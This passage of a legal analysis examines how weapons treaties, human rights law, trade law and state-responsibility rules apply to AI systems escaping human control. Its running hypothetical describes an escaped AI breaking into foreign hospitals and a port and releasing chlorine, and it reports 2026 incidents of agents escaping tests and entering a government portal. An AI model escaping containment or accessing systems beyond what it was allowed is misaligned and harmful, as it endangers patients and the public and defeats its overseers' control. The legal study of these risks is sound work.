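Even if the talks had produced a strict treaty, it would have covered only part of the risk of losing control of AI. It could have addressed a drone that keeps attacking after its operators order it to stop, or a targeting system that widens its own mission. Such failures could kill many people, and it makes sense to regulate them where soldiers rely on these weapons.

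But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons applies to armed conflict, and a company can lose control of a system in peacetime. The experts' description also requires a weapon, a target and loss of life. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital network might loosely be said to select and engage a target, and people might die as a result, but it would be a stretch to call a research model in a company's test environment a weapon. The broad wording that worries Sari does not cover such a model either, because it brings in civilian technology only when it operates together with a weapon.

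The remedies also differ. A commander can keep a weapon under control by limiting the area and duration of an attack and keeping a way to switch the weapon off. A developer of a general-purpose system has to contain it during training and testing, perhaps months before anyone has chosen a use for it. The December 2025 draft does call for testing, but that testing is meant to establish how a weapon will perform in its expected use.

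### The escaped system in State B

Suppose that State A has joined all three treaties and obeys Resolution 1540, and that a system built by a private developer there escapes into State B's hospitals and port. State A has breached none of the treaties, because no nuclear device, toxic chemical or biological agent is involved. Resolution 1540 would not help State B either, except in the unlikely case that the system counted as a related material. The autonomous weapons talks have produced no rule that State B could invoke. State B would be in the same position if a government laboratory in State A had built the system, so the obstacle is not that the developer is private.

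Now suppose the system also opens the valves at a chemical plant in State B and releases a cloud of chlorine that kills people. The plant's owners intended the chlorine for water treatment, and no person meant to poison anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention refers to what chemicals are "intended" for, but its text does not specify whether a machine's goals could count. State B would have trouble showing that State A had breached the treaty, especially because the release happened outside State A's territory.

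The outcome would be different if the escaped system used an automated laboratory in State A to produce a pathogen with no peaceful justification. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a government to restrain "natural and legal persons", and an AI system is neither. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, however, requires State A to prevent the production of such agents on its territory and does not specify who or what the producer must be. If State A had taken no measures to stop laboratories from filling such an order, State B could complain to the Security Council before anyone fell ill.

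## Human rights treaties: do they need an identifiable victim?

Some lawyers say that human rights law assumes an identifiable victim. If they are right, it is of little use against a runaway AI system that might harm anybody. By contrast, a government that complains to the Security Council about an illegal germ laboratory does not have to name the people the germs might kill.

A government's duty to protect life under human rights treaties does not depend on an identifiable victim, although a person's right to take that government to a court or committee usually does. A government can therefore breach the duty even if nobody is in a position to complain, just as a factory can break safety law on a day when no worker gets hurt.

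### The duty to protect life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives every human being a right to life and requires the law to protect it. The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, states in its 2018 *General comment No. 36* that a state can violate Article 6 through an omission, and that the harm need not be intentional if it was "foreseeable and preventable". So it does not matter that nobody at the company in State A wanted its system to escape.

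States must also exercise due diligence against threats from private persons and companies whose conduct is not attributable to the state. They must adopt laws or other measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and supervise private bodies such as hospitals and transport companies. A state may breach Article 6 even if the threat never kills anyone. The main limit is that the measures must be reasonable and not place a disproportionate burden on the state. A duty to check how AI developers contain dangerous systems would fit this standard quite easily, but a duty to stop all AI development would be much harder to justify.

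The Committee recommends that states prepare disaster plans for, among other things, "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services", which is the kind of damage in the running example. But this recommendation is for the state whose people are in danger. If State B's hospitals had no plan for working without computers, the patients' families might have a complaint against State B, which would be easier to bring than one against State A.

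General comments do not bind states, although the International Court of Justice has said it gives the Committee's interpretations great weight. The Covenant itself binds the United States, which ratified it in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so a claim against China would have to rely on customary law.

### From identified individuals to the public at large

European case law gives some support to the idea that the right to life protects only identifiable people. In 1988 a London teacher obsessed with his pupil Ahmet Osman shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored warnings. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state fails in its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of identified individuals from someone's criminal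 acts, and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The family lost on this point because the Court did not think the police should have recognised such a risk.

*Osman* was about police protection. The police cannot guard everyone who might become the victim of a crime, so a court needs some way to decide whom they should have guarded. A government that allows a dangerous activity, however, can usually reduce the danger for everyone at once by regulating it. If *Osman* were the only test, human rights law would be of little use against loss of control, because nobody can predict which hospital's patients an escaped AI system will harm.

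The Court dealt with that kind of danger in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993 a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby slum houses in waste and killed 39 people. Experts had warned about the methane two years earlier. The authorities could not have known which residents would die, but the Court still found that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that this right applies to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and inform the public about the risks.

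This could apply to a company that tests hacking agents with reduced safeguards, but the situations differ. A public authority ran the tip, the people in danger lived next to it, and the dangers of methane were well known. The Court has not yet had to decide how much a government must do about a private activity whose dangers are as poorly understood as those of advanced AI.

Two points in the European Court of Human Rights' climate judgment, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), would help such a case. The Court confirmed that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private industry properly, and that this duty covers inherent risks as well as actual harm. It also repeated that nobody has to prove the harm would not have happened but for the state's failure. It is enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome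 or mitigating the harm". State A therefore could not defend itself just by arguing that a clever system might have escaped anyway. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, and evidence of this sort might satisfy the test.

### Who counts as a victim

Individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations can complain to the European Court of Human Rights only if they claim to be victims of a violation. The Court does not accept an *actio popularis*, a case that someone brings on behalf of the general public. This rule stops people from challenging laws merely because they dislike them, but it also makes it harder to bring a case about a risk that affects everyone.

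In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. One of the four, who wore a pacemaker, had collapsed from the heat in a doctor's waiting room. The Court set two conditions for individuals to qualify as victims (quoted in University of Victoria, 2026). They must face "a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects of climate change", and there must be "a pressing need" to protect them individually because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. None of the four women met these conditions.

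The association, which had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73, did have standing. To have standing, an association must be lawfully established, work to protect people affected by climate change, and be genuinely able to represent them. Its members do not each have to qualify as victims. The Court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had never quantified how much the country could still emit. The Court did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

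Lawyers have criticised the contrast between the two sets of conditions. Sefkow-Werner, in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, points out that the Court set a high threshold for individuals but applied mostly formal criteria to the association. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* goes further and argues that the judgment effectively excludes individual victims. It seems odd that a woman who collapsed in the heat cannot bring a complaint while the association she joined can. But if age and poor health had been enough, a large part of Europe's population would have qualified as victims, and the ban on the *actio popularis* would have meant little.

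Individuals can have standing even when many people share the risk. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned the illegal dumping and burning of waste in an area of Campania with almost three million inhabitants. The Court accepted residents of the affected municipalities as victims and found a violation of the right to life, although they had not proved that the pollution had made them ill. It used municipal boundaries to separate the people at risk from everyone else. However, the Court denied standing to the associations in that case, so an association complaining about AI cannot count on the exception made for climate change.

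A claim about loss of control would also need good evidence. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings neither Switzerland nor the other governments in the case had challenged. It could therefore treat the threat as a fact. The closest equivalent for AI is the February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, which found no immediate risk of loss of control from current systems. The incidents later that year make it much easier to prove that AI agents can escape from tests, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

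A government can bring a human rights complaint against another government even if none of its own citizens is a victim. Under Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights, any party may complain of any alleged breach by another party. In 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought cases against Greece over the military regime's treatment of Greeks. The Covenant has a similar but weaker procedure for states that have accepted it, including the United States and Australia. It can lead to mediation and a report but not a binding judgment, and states have shown almost no interest in using it. An Australian could not complain to the Human Rights Committee about the United States, because the United States has not joined the separate protocol that allows individual complaints.

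### When the people at risk live abroad

The victims in the running example would be easy to identify. If patients died because an escaped system had shut down their hospital, State B would know their names. The difficulty is that they live in State B, while human rights treaties mostly oblige a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory.

The European Court of Human Rights took a strict view of jurisdiction in *Duarte Agostinho*, which it decided on the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) describes how six young people from Portugal complained about heatwaves and wildfires that they attributed partly to other countries' greenhouse gases. They brought the case against Portugal and 32 other states. The Court's press release, *Grand Chamber decision Duarte Agostinho and Others v.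 Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), confirms that Portugal had to answer for any violation of their rights because they lived there. Their case against Portugal still failed because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. They also argued that exceptional circumstances justified extending the other states' jurisdiction beyond their own territory, but the Court rejected this argument.

According to an article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, the decision rests on the principle that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad only if it has effective control over them, and control over the source of the harm is not enough. The article calls the result odd, because a state can be responsible for harmful conduct under the general rules of international law and still owe the victims nothing under the European Convention. The decision is consistent with an earlier visa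 case against Belgium, in which the Court held that a national decision does not create jurisdiction merely because it affects people abroad (summarised in Landmark Chambers' *Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights hands down important judgment on extraterritoriality*).

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave almost the opposite answer in its Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 (2017). Colombia had asked about large construction projects that might damage the Caribbean Sea. The court replied that people abroad come within a state's jurisdiction if the state effectively controls an activity and there is a causal link between that activity and the harm to them. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted much the same test in a climate case that Greta Thunberg and other young people had brought.

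Under the Inter-American test, the patients in State B would have a reasonable argument, because State A can regulate the developer and switch off its computers. But the opinion is advisory and concerned environmental damage. It also interprets a treaty that the United States has signed but never ratified. The Inter-American Court could apply the test in a binding judgment only if State A were a country such as Brazil or Mexico.

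The UN Human Rights Committee's view is more relevant to American developers. The Committee considers that states must regulate activities on their territory, expressly including those of companies based there, if they directly and reasonably foreseeably affect the right to life of people abroad. The United States disagrees and has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both on a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The wording of Article 2 gives this position some support. The International Court of Justice has accepted that the Covenant can apply outside a state's borders, but the leading example was occupied territory, where the state's own forces were present. The situation is quite different when a privately owned system causes damage at a hospital abroad through the internet.

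### Future generations

Some of the most serious scenarios would harm people who do not exist yet. *KlimaSeniorinnen* mentions future generations often, but the Court held that states' obligations under the Convention extend to people alive now. It also reasoned that the case for judicial review is stronger because future people cannot take part in today's decisions and politicians may put short-term interests first.

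The Human Rights Committee likewise says that environmental damage and climate change threaten the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life. It advises states to pay attention to the precautionary approach, but it does so in a paragraph about the environment. Neither body has held that an unborn person can bring a complaint.

Human extinction would leave no future generation to suffer an injury. A philosopher might still regard the loss of those possible lives as the worst part of the event. A human rights claim would have to be based on the harm to people alive at the time, which should be enough, since the event would kill all of them.

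### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The treaty that sounds most relevant is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe, which the European Court of Human Rights is part of, opened it for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can also join. It covers activities throughout the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its parties must take measures to identify, prevent and reduce the risks, keep monitoring them, and require testing before first use where appropriate.

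These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", but can do so either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts that these may include voluntary measures. State A could therefore argue that it had complied by encouraging its developers to follow a safety code, although a code that everyone ignored would do little to address the risk.

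The treaty also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Several of the systems that escaped in 2026 did so during tests. In hindsight, a test in which an agent can reach a hospital's computers could clearly interfere with human rights. But before the test, the developer will probably say that the environment is closed and that the exemption applies, and a regulator would have to examine the environment to check.

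The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exception a blanket exemption, which is slightly too strong because those activities must still comply with existing human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, so a developer could not take its whole business outside the treaty by selling one model to an intelligence agency.

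The treaty's remedies would do little for a patient in State B. Parties must provide effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but only to the extent that their other international obligations already require such remedies. People must be able to complain to a national authority and get enough information to contest decisions made with AI. This helps someone if an algorithm has rejected their application for welfare benefits, but a patient whose hospital has lost its computers has no decision to contest and may have no access to an authority in State A. The treaty creates no international court, and parties are to settle their disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. According to the explanatory report, the treaty is not intended to create new human rights obligations.

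One provision requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI risks to human rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, but the company did not tell Australian officials until September. If both countries had been parties and the American government had known about the breach, Australia could have argued that the United States should have told it.

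However, the convention was not in force in early December 2026. It can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it and at least three more months have passed. In late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU does not count towards the three member states. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived in December, the treaty would not enter into force until April 2027. Neither Australia, which helped to negotiate the treaty, nor China was among the signatories.

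### The patients in State B and a threat to everyone

Suppose the escaped system locks State B's hospitals out of their computers for weeks and several patients die. After the incidents of 2026, State A would struggle to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable. If State A had no rules on how developers contain dangerous systems, its failure would resemble Turkey's in *Öneryıldız*. The patients' families could prove who died and, with some effort, why. But if both states were parties to the European Convention, the families' complaint against State A would probably fail because State A had no control over the patients. The port operator could not rely on the right to life, since it lost only money.

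Human rights law therefore fails to help State B more because the harm crossed a border than because there is no identifiable victim. If the same system had shut down a hospital in State A, the families there could have gone to their own courts and then, if necessary, to the European Court of Human Rights.

Suppose a developer in State A is about to train a system that many experts believe could permanently escape human control and kill everyone. State A's own residents are among those in danger, so State A has a duty to protect their lives. How much that duty requires is open to dispute, because governments and courts would have to decide whether an uncertain catastrophe is "reasonably foreseeable" and how much it is reasonable to spend to prevent it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle obliges states to act despite the uncertainty.

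The lack of an identifiable victim causes a problem here. A resident of State A could not show that she was more exposed than her neighbours, or than anyone else on Earth, so the European Court might treat her complaint as an *actio popularis* and refuse to hear it. An association would have a better chance if the Court extended its climate exception to AI, but *Cannavacciuolo* suggests that it would be reluctant to do so.

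State B could bring a case more easily if both states were parties to the European Convention. It could complain that State A was failing to protect its own people, as the Scandinavian governments complained on behalf of Greeks. That would avoid the victim requirement and the problem of jurisdiction, although State B would be relying on the rights of foreigners to protect its own population.

A judgment would be useful only if it came before the escape. The European Court can order interim measures within days, but it normally does so only when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm, and most of its orders stop deportations, which have a set date. If control over AI were lost gradually, State B might be unable to show that the harm was imminent until it was too late to prevent it.

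## Trade and investment law: a limit on regulation, not a duty to regulate

State B can protect itself without waiting for a court by barring the developer's products from its market, which many governments would find easier than proving a human rights violation. But State A could then bring a trade complaint against State B. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit government interference with trade, and none of them requires a government to stop dangerous software from harming people abroad. The claim that economic law assumes a link to trade is therefore mostly right, although some treaties use trade restrictions for aims that have little to do with commerce.

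### What brings a matter under trade law

The WTO's main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and its main agreement on services is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The GATS applies to "measures by Members affecting trade in services", which include laws, regulations and administrative decisions. Newer agreements define their scope in much the same way. The digital trade chapter of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), as quoted in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), covers "measures adopted or maintained by a Party that affect trade by electronic means". The UK's trade agreement with India has almost identical wording.

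When the system escapes from State A into State B's hospitals, no government has adopted a measure and nobody has bought or sold anything. State B could argue that State A's failure to regulate was itself a measure, since the WTO's Appellate Body has accepted that omissions can count. But State B would still have to identify a WTO obligation that State A had breached, and no WTO rule requires governments to contain software. The GATT also allows complaints about "any other situation" that deprives a member of its benefits under the agreement. A port's inability to unload ships might barely qualify, but no WTO ruling has been based on that clause.

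Trade agreements can contain duties to regulate. Under the USMCA, each party must have laws against online consumer fraud and rules that protect personal information. On cybersecurity, the parties need only "endeavor" to work together against malicious intrusions and to encourage companies to manage their risks. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Canadian government portal instead of an Australian one, Canada could have cited the cybersecurity provision when it asked American officials for information, but it would have struggled to prove a breach. States could write a firmer duty to supervise AI developers into a trade agreement, but so far they have not.

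### Restrictions on AI models in 2026

Governments have already restricted access to particular models, though for reasons other than loss of control. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the American government applied export controls to two of the company's models, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model. The government was worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities. According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026),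 more than 100 cybersecurity experts objected that the models were not uniquely good at hacking and that the order deprived defenders of a useful tool.

A foreign government would have had trouble challenging that order at the WTO. The GATT restricts export bans as well as import bans, but people mostly use these models over the internet, which looks more like a service than a good. The GATS covers services, but it mainly governs how a government treats foreign suppliers, and this order stopped an American supplier from serving foreigners.

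In October, the Department of Homeland Security barred federal civilian agencies from buying or using products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The reason was the risk that sensitive data could reach Beijing (Stan, *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026). China objected (SecurityWeek, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026). But the WTO's main rules on market access exempt what governments buy for their own use, and so does the USMCA's digital trade chapter. If State B's public hospitals stopped buying the developer's models, State A would have little basis for a complaint unless both states had also joined the WTO's separate agreement on government procurement.

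### State B bars the model

Suppose State B goes further and forbids anyone on its territory to sell or use the developer's models. The legality of the ban depends largely on whether a model is a good or a service. A robot with a built-in model is a good and a chatbot on a website is probably a service, but the status of downloaded software is disputed. The USMCA's drafters said in a footnote that they took no position on the question. The GATT generally prohibits bans on importing goods, whereas the GATS prohibits bans on foreign services mainly in sectors that a state has promised to open. If State B has opened its market for computer services, its ban is probably a breach. In a 2005 case that Antigua brought over internet gambling, the Appellate Body treated an American ban on remote betting as a quota of zero.

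State B would then rely on the general exceptions. Article XX(b) of the GATT and Article XIV(b) of the GATS both allow measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". The GATS also allows measures necessary to maintain public order if there is a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A lockout that endangers patients fits the health aim, and a paralysed port might fit the public order aim.

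To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO tribunals weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They then ask whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. In 2001, Canada lost a challenge to France's ban on asbestos. Canada had argued that France could allow controlled use instead, but the Appellate Body held that France was entitled to aim for no risk. It also held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. This would help State B, because experts disagree about how likely a serious loss of control is. The ruling concerned a trade exception, so it does not settle how far the precautionary principle obliges states to act.

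State B would find it harder to show that the ban contributes to safety. Asbestos fibres come with the product, so a ban keeps them out, but an escaped agent can arrive over the internet even if nobody in State B is a customer. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal during an internal evaluation, so a ban on ChatGPT in Australia would not have stopped it. State B would have to argue that the ban gives the developer a reason to contain its tests properly, or that it keeps hospitals from depending on an unreliable model.

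A WTO dispute over shrimp imports offers some support for the first argument. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use nets that sea turtles could escape. In 1998, the Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could in principle be lawful even though the fishing took place abroad, but it found that the United States was applying the ban unfairly. The United States made the scheme more flexible, tried seriously to negotiate a turtle treaty, and won a second ruling in 2001. State B might likewise make access to its market depend on how developers in State A contain their systems during testing. The comparison is imperfect because the United States relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, which does not require a measure to be "necessary", and because the turtles migrated through American waters.

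Even a necessary measure fails if the government applies it in a way that discriminates unjustifiably or is really meant to protect local companies. The United States lost the gambling case on this point because its law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. Several American developers disclosed break-ins by their AI agents in 2026, so a state that banned only one developer's models would need to explain why. A state would probably lose if it banned foreign models but let local ones with the same record stay on sale.

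The security exceptions in Article XXI of the GATT and Article XIV *bis* of the GATS are worded more generously, covering action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but they apply only in listed situations, chiefly those involving nuclear materials, military supplies, or war or another "emergency in international relations". Bot Populi, a website that criticises digital trade rules, calls the exception extremely limited. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that tribunals may check whether such an emergency exists, and described one as a situation of armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis. An accident for which State A has apologised is unlikely to qualify. State B would have a better case if it reasonably suspected an attack, as Hugging Face did at first.

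The United States denies that tribunals can review such decisions at all. When panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it appealed to an Appellate Body that no longer had any members, so the rulings never became binding. State B could block a ruling against it in the same way.

State B might prefer a general safety rule to a ban. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a rule for goods such as cars and medical devices must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". Safety and national security are legitimate objectives, and a tribunal must take into account what would happen if the rule failed to achieve them. A government should normally base its rule on international standards and let other members comment on a draft, but if a safety problem is urgent, it can adopt the rule first and notify them afterwards. *Compatibility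 of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* examines the European Union's AI Act under both this agreement and the GATS. Trade specialists tend to see such laws as obstacles. For example, Stephenson and Li (2026), in *How a new generation of trade barriers is reshaping global services*, count differing national rules on AI among the biggest new barriers to trade in services.

### Source code and AI audits

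A regulator may ask to inspect a foreign AI model to check whether it is safe, but many digital trade agreements restrict such requests. Software companies feared that governments would demand their source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of doing business. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that American trade officials saw such demands in China as part of a wider problem of forced technology transfer.

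Article 19.16 of the USMCA forbids a party to require access to source code owned by a person of another party as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban extends to algorithms expressed in the code. Regulators and courts may still demand the code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as they guard against leaks. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, has a similar ban, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The article lets a government require changes to the code to make it comply with the law, but does not expressly let the government see the code.

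Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, argue that these clauses hinder AI audits. Thorough auditors may need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the training code and the developer's internal test results. They warn that if regulators lack access before a product goes on sale, they may discover a breach only after someone has been harmed. They also report that the EU scaled back its AI Act plans to stay within its trade commitments, and that the United States withdrew its support for source-code clauses in October 2023 to keep room for regulation. The Monitor, a Canadian magazine, makes a similar complaint about the USMCA.

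Defenders of the clauses, such as the American think tank ITIF (2026), say the clauses protect intellectual property from forced disclosure. Jones and colleagues reply that the governments known for demanding disclosure have not signed treaties with these clauses, and that trade secrets law already protects companies. The argument continues in the current review of the USMCA. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* reports that industry groups want stronger source-code rules. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) had found no changes in effect as of 18 October.

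Much of this dispute is about wording. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", which fits billions of learned numbers poorly, so a regulator could argue that weights are not covered. But Jones and colleagues point out that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, and a tribunal might read the term broadly enough to include training data. It is also unclear whether a routine check of every new model is a "specific" examination, and critics think the USMCA allows only case-by-case access. The newer agreement between the UK and Ukraine also gives "designated conformity assessment" bodies access, but it doesn't define them, so a private audit firm may or may not qualify.

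The clauses matter less for loss of control than this argument suggests. They protect software owned by people or companies from another party to the agreement, so they don't limit State A's inspection of its own developers' code. A trade agreement therefore gives State A no excuse for failing to supervise those developers, except perhaps where a foreign company owns the software. The clauses are more of an obstacle for State B, but after an incident it would have good grounds for a specific investigation.

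### Investment claims

A developer that has invested abroad might also sue the foreign government under an investment treaty if a safety rule costs it money. State B could face such a claim if it closed the developer's local data centre. The risk is limited because tribunals give governments some room to protect the public. In 2016, for example, a tribunal rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris over Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets. An American developer cannot normally use an investment treaty against the United States, so these treaties do little to deter a host state from regulating its own companies.

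Many investment treaties also promise foreign investors "full protection and security", which tribunals have read as a duty to take reasonable care to protect investors' property. If a foreign company owned the port in State B, it might complain that the port was inadequately protected against escaped AI systems. But State B would have to answer that complaint, even though the system came from State A.

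### Trade restrictions that serve other treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It also bans trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, unless those countries show that they comply anyway. The ban discouraged countries from staying out and producing the chemicals for everyone else. Every UN member eventually joined, although cheaper substitutes and money for poorer countries helped too. Nobody has brought a WTO case against the Protocol's trade ban.

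Under the Basel Convention of 1989, a state may not allow hazardous waste to be exported until the importing state has consented in writing. Parties may trade such waste with non-parties only under a separate agreement with comparable safeguards. If a private exporter ships waste illegally, the exporting state must ensure that the exporter takes it back, or must take it back itself. A state can therefore have duties over a private company's dangerous exports even if nobody's commercial interests have suffered.

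These examples show that states can use trade restrictions to protect people and the environment. But the duties come from the environmental treaties, and WTO law only permits states to carry them out. States that agreed to supervise AI developers could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that did not. Customs officers can stop chips or waste much more easily than a copy of a model, which can cross a border as a file. Basel's consent procedure would not have helped State B, because it depends on the exporter knowing that something is about to leave, and the developer in State A did not know this.

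## When the conduct of an AI system counts as the conduct of a state

None of the specialised regimes makes State A answer for what the escaped system did to State B's hospitals and port. The general law of state responsibility might, if the system's conduct counted as State A's own. That depends mostly on who was running the system. An AI system's conduct is fairly easy to attribute to a state when its army or a ministry uses the system, but usually can't be attributed to the state when a private company does. The system's autonomy matters less than much of the literature suggests, at least while someone is still running it.

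### The rules on attribution

Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, State B must prove that there was a breach and that the conduct is attributable to State A. Articles 4 to 11 set out when conduct is attributable (full text in Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). International courts rely on the Articles so often that the United Nations publishes collections of the decisions, arranged by article.

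Article 4 covers the organs of a state, such as ministries, courts, police forces and armies, whatever the rank of the official involved. Article 5 adds people and companies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority. In its commentary on the Articles, the Commission gives the example of a private security firm that guards prisoners under contract.

Under Article 7, when a state organ or a body covered by Article 5 acts in an official capacity, its conduct is still the state's conduct even if it exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions. In 1914, Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire and shot him when he did not pay. Nobody had ordered this, but a claims commission later held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position to do it.

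Private conduct is not normally attributable to a state. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility makes an exception for people who are in fact "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. Article 11 makes another for conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act. But Ayatollah Khomeini then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the Court held Iran responsible for the occupation from that point on.

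### Effective control

Most attempts to hold a state responsible for private conduct depend on the meaning of "control" in Article 8. In the 1980s, the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice asked whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect an American organ, which Álvarez Ortega (2015) calls the "strict control" or "agency" test. The Court found that they did not. It then held that the rebels' abuses would be American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them, and that providing money, weapons and training was not enough. The United States was responsible only for its own acts, such as laying mines in Nicaragua's harbours and arming the rebels.

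The Court confirmed this in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbia had supplied those forces and paid some of their officers, but Bosnia had to prove that Serbia had given instructions for, or effectively controlled, the particular operation. Bosnia couldn't prove this, so the Court held that the massacre was not Serbia's act, although Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had earlier used a looser test of "overall control" over an armed group. The Court rejected this test for state responsibility because it would make states answer for too much.

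If State A had given its developer subsidies, cheap electricity and early access to government data, State B still could not attribute the escape to State A on that basis. State B would need evidence that State A's officials directed or controlled the particular operation that went wrong.

### A military operates the system

In mid-2024, a swarm of ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that this was probably the first time fully autonomous drones had killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, said that AI had identified the targets. Aurel Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, describes the attack as a one-off weapons test by the Ukrainian armed forces, which Kokhanovskyy disclosed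 in a *New Scientist* report in June 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that similar machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and argues that international law does not cover such killings because it governs human decisions.

When an autonomous weapon strikes a target its operator never intended, criminal courts face a serious problem, since most war crimes require some form of intent. The problem is much smaller for state responsibility, because an army is an organ of the state under Article 4 and its weapons are its tools. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, concludes that such a strike is an act of the state that launched the attack. In her view, the question of attribution "simply does not arise".

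In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin reaches nearly the same result by different reasoning. The Articles cover only what human beings do or fail to do, so she looks for a human decision that helped cause the breach. If a soldier uses image recognition as an aid to eyesight, the soldier's own decision is enough. If an air defence system fires automatically, the relevant decision is the one to switch it on and set its limits, because the operator has too little time to intervene. If a system recommends targets faster than anyone can check them, the operator's approval may mean little, but commanders still chose to adopt the system.

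Boutin has doubts only about possible future systems that behave as independent agents beyond human control, because she thinks their link to a human decision might be "too vague and weak". One solution would be to treat such a system as an agent acting under the state's direction or control, but she is wary of this because it would imply that machines can be legal or moral persons.

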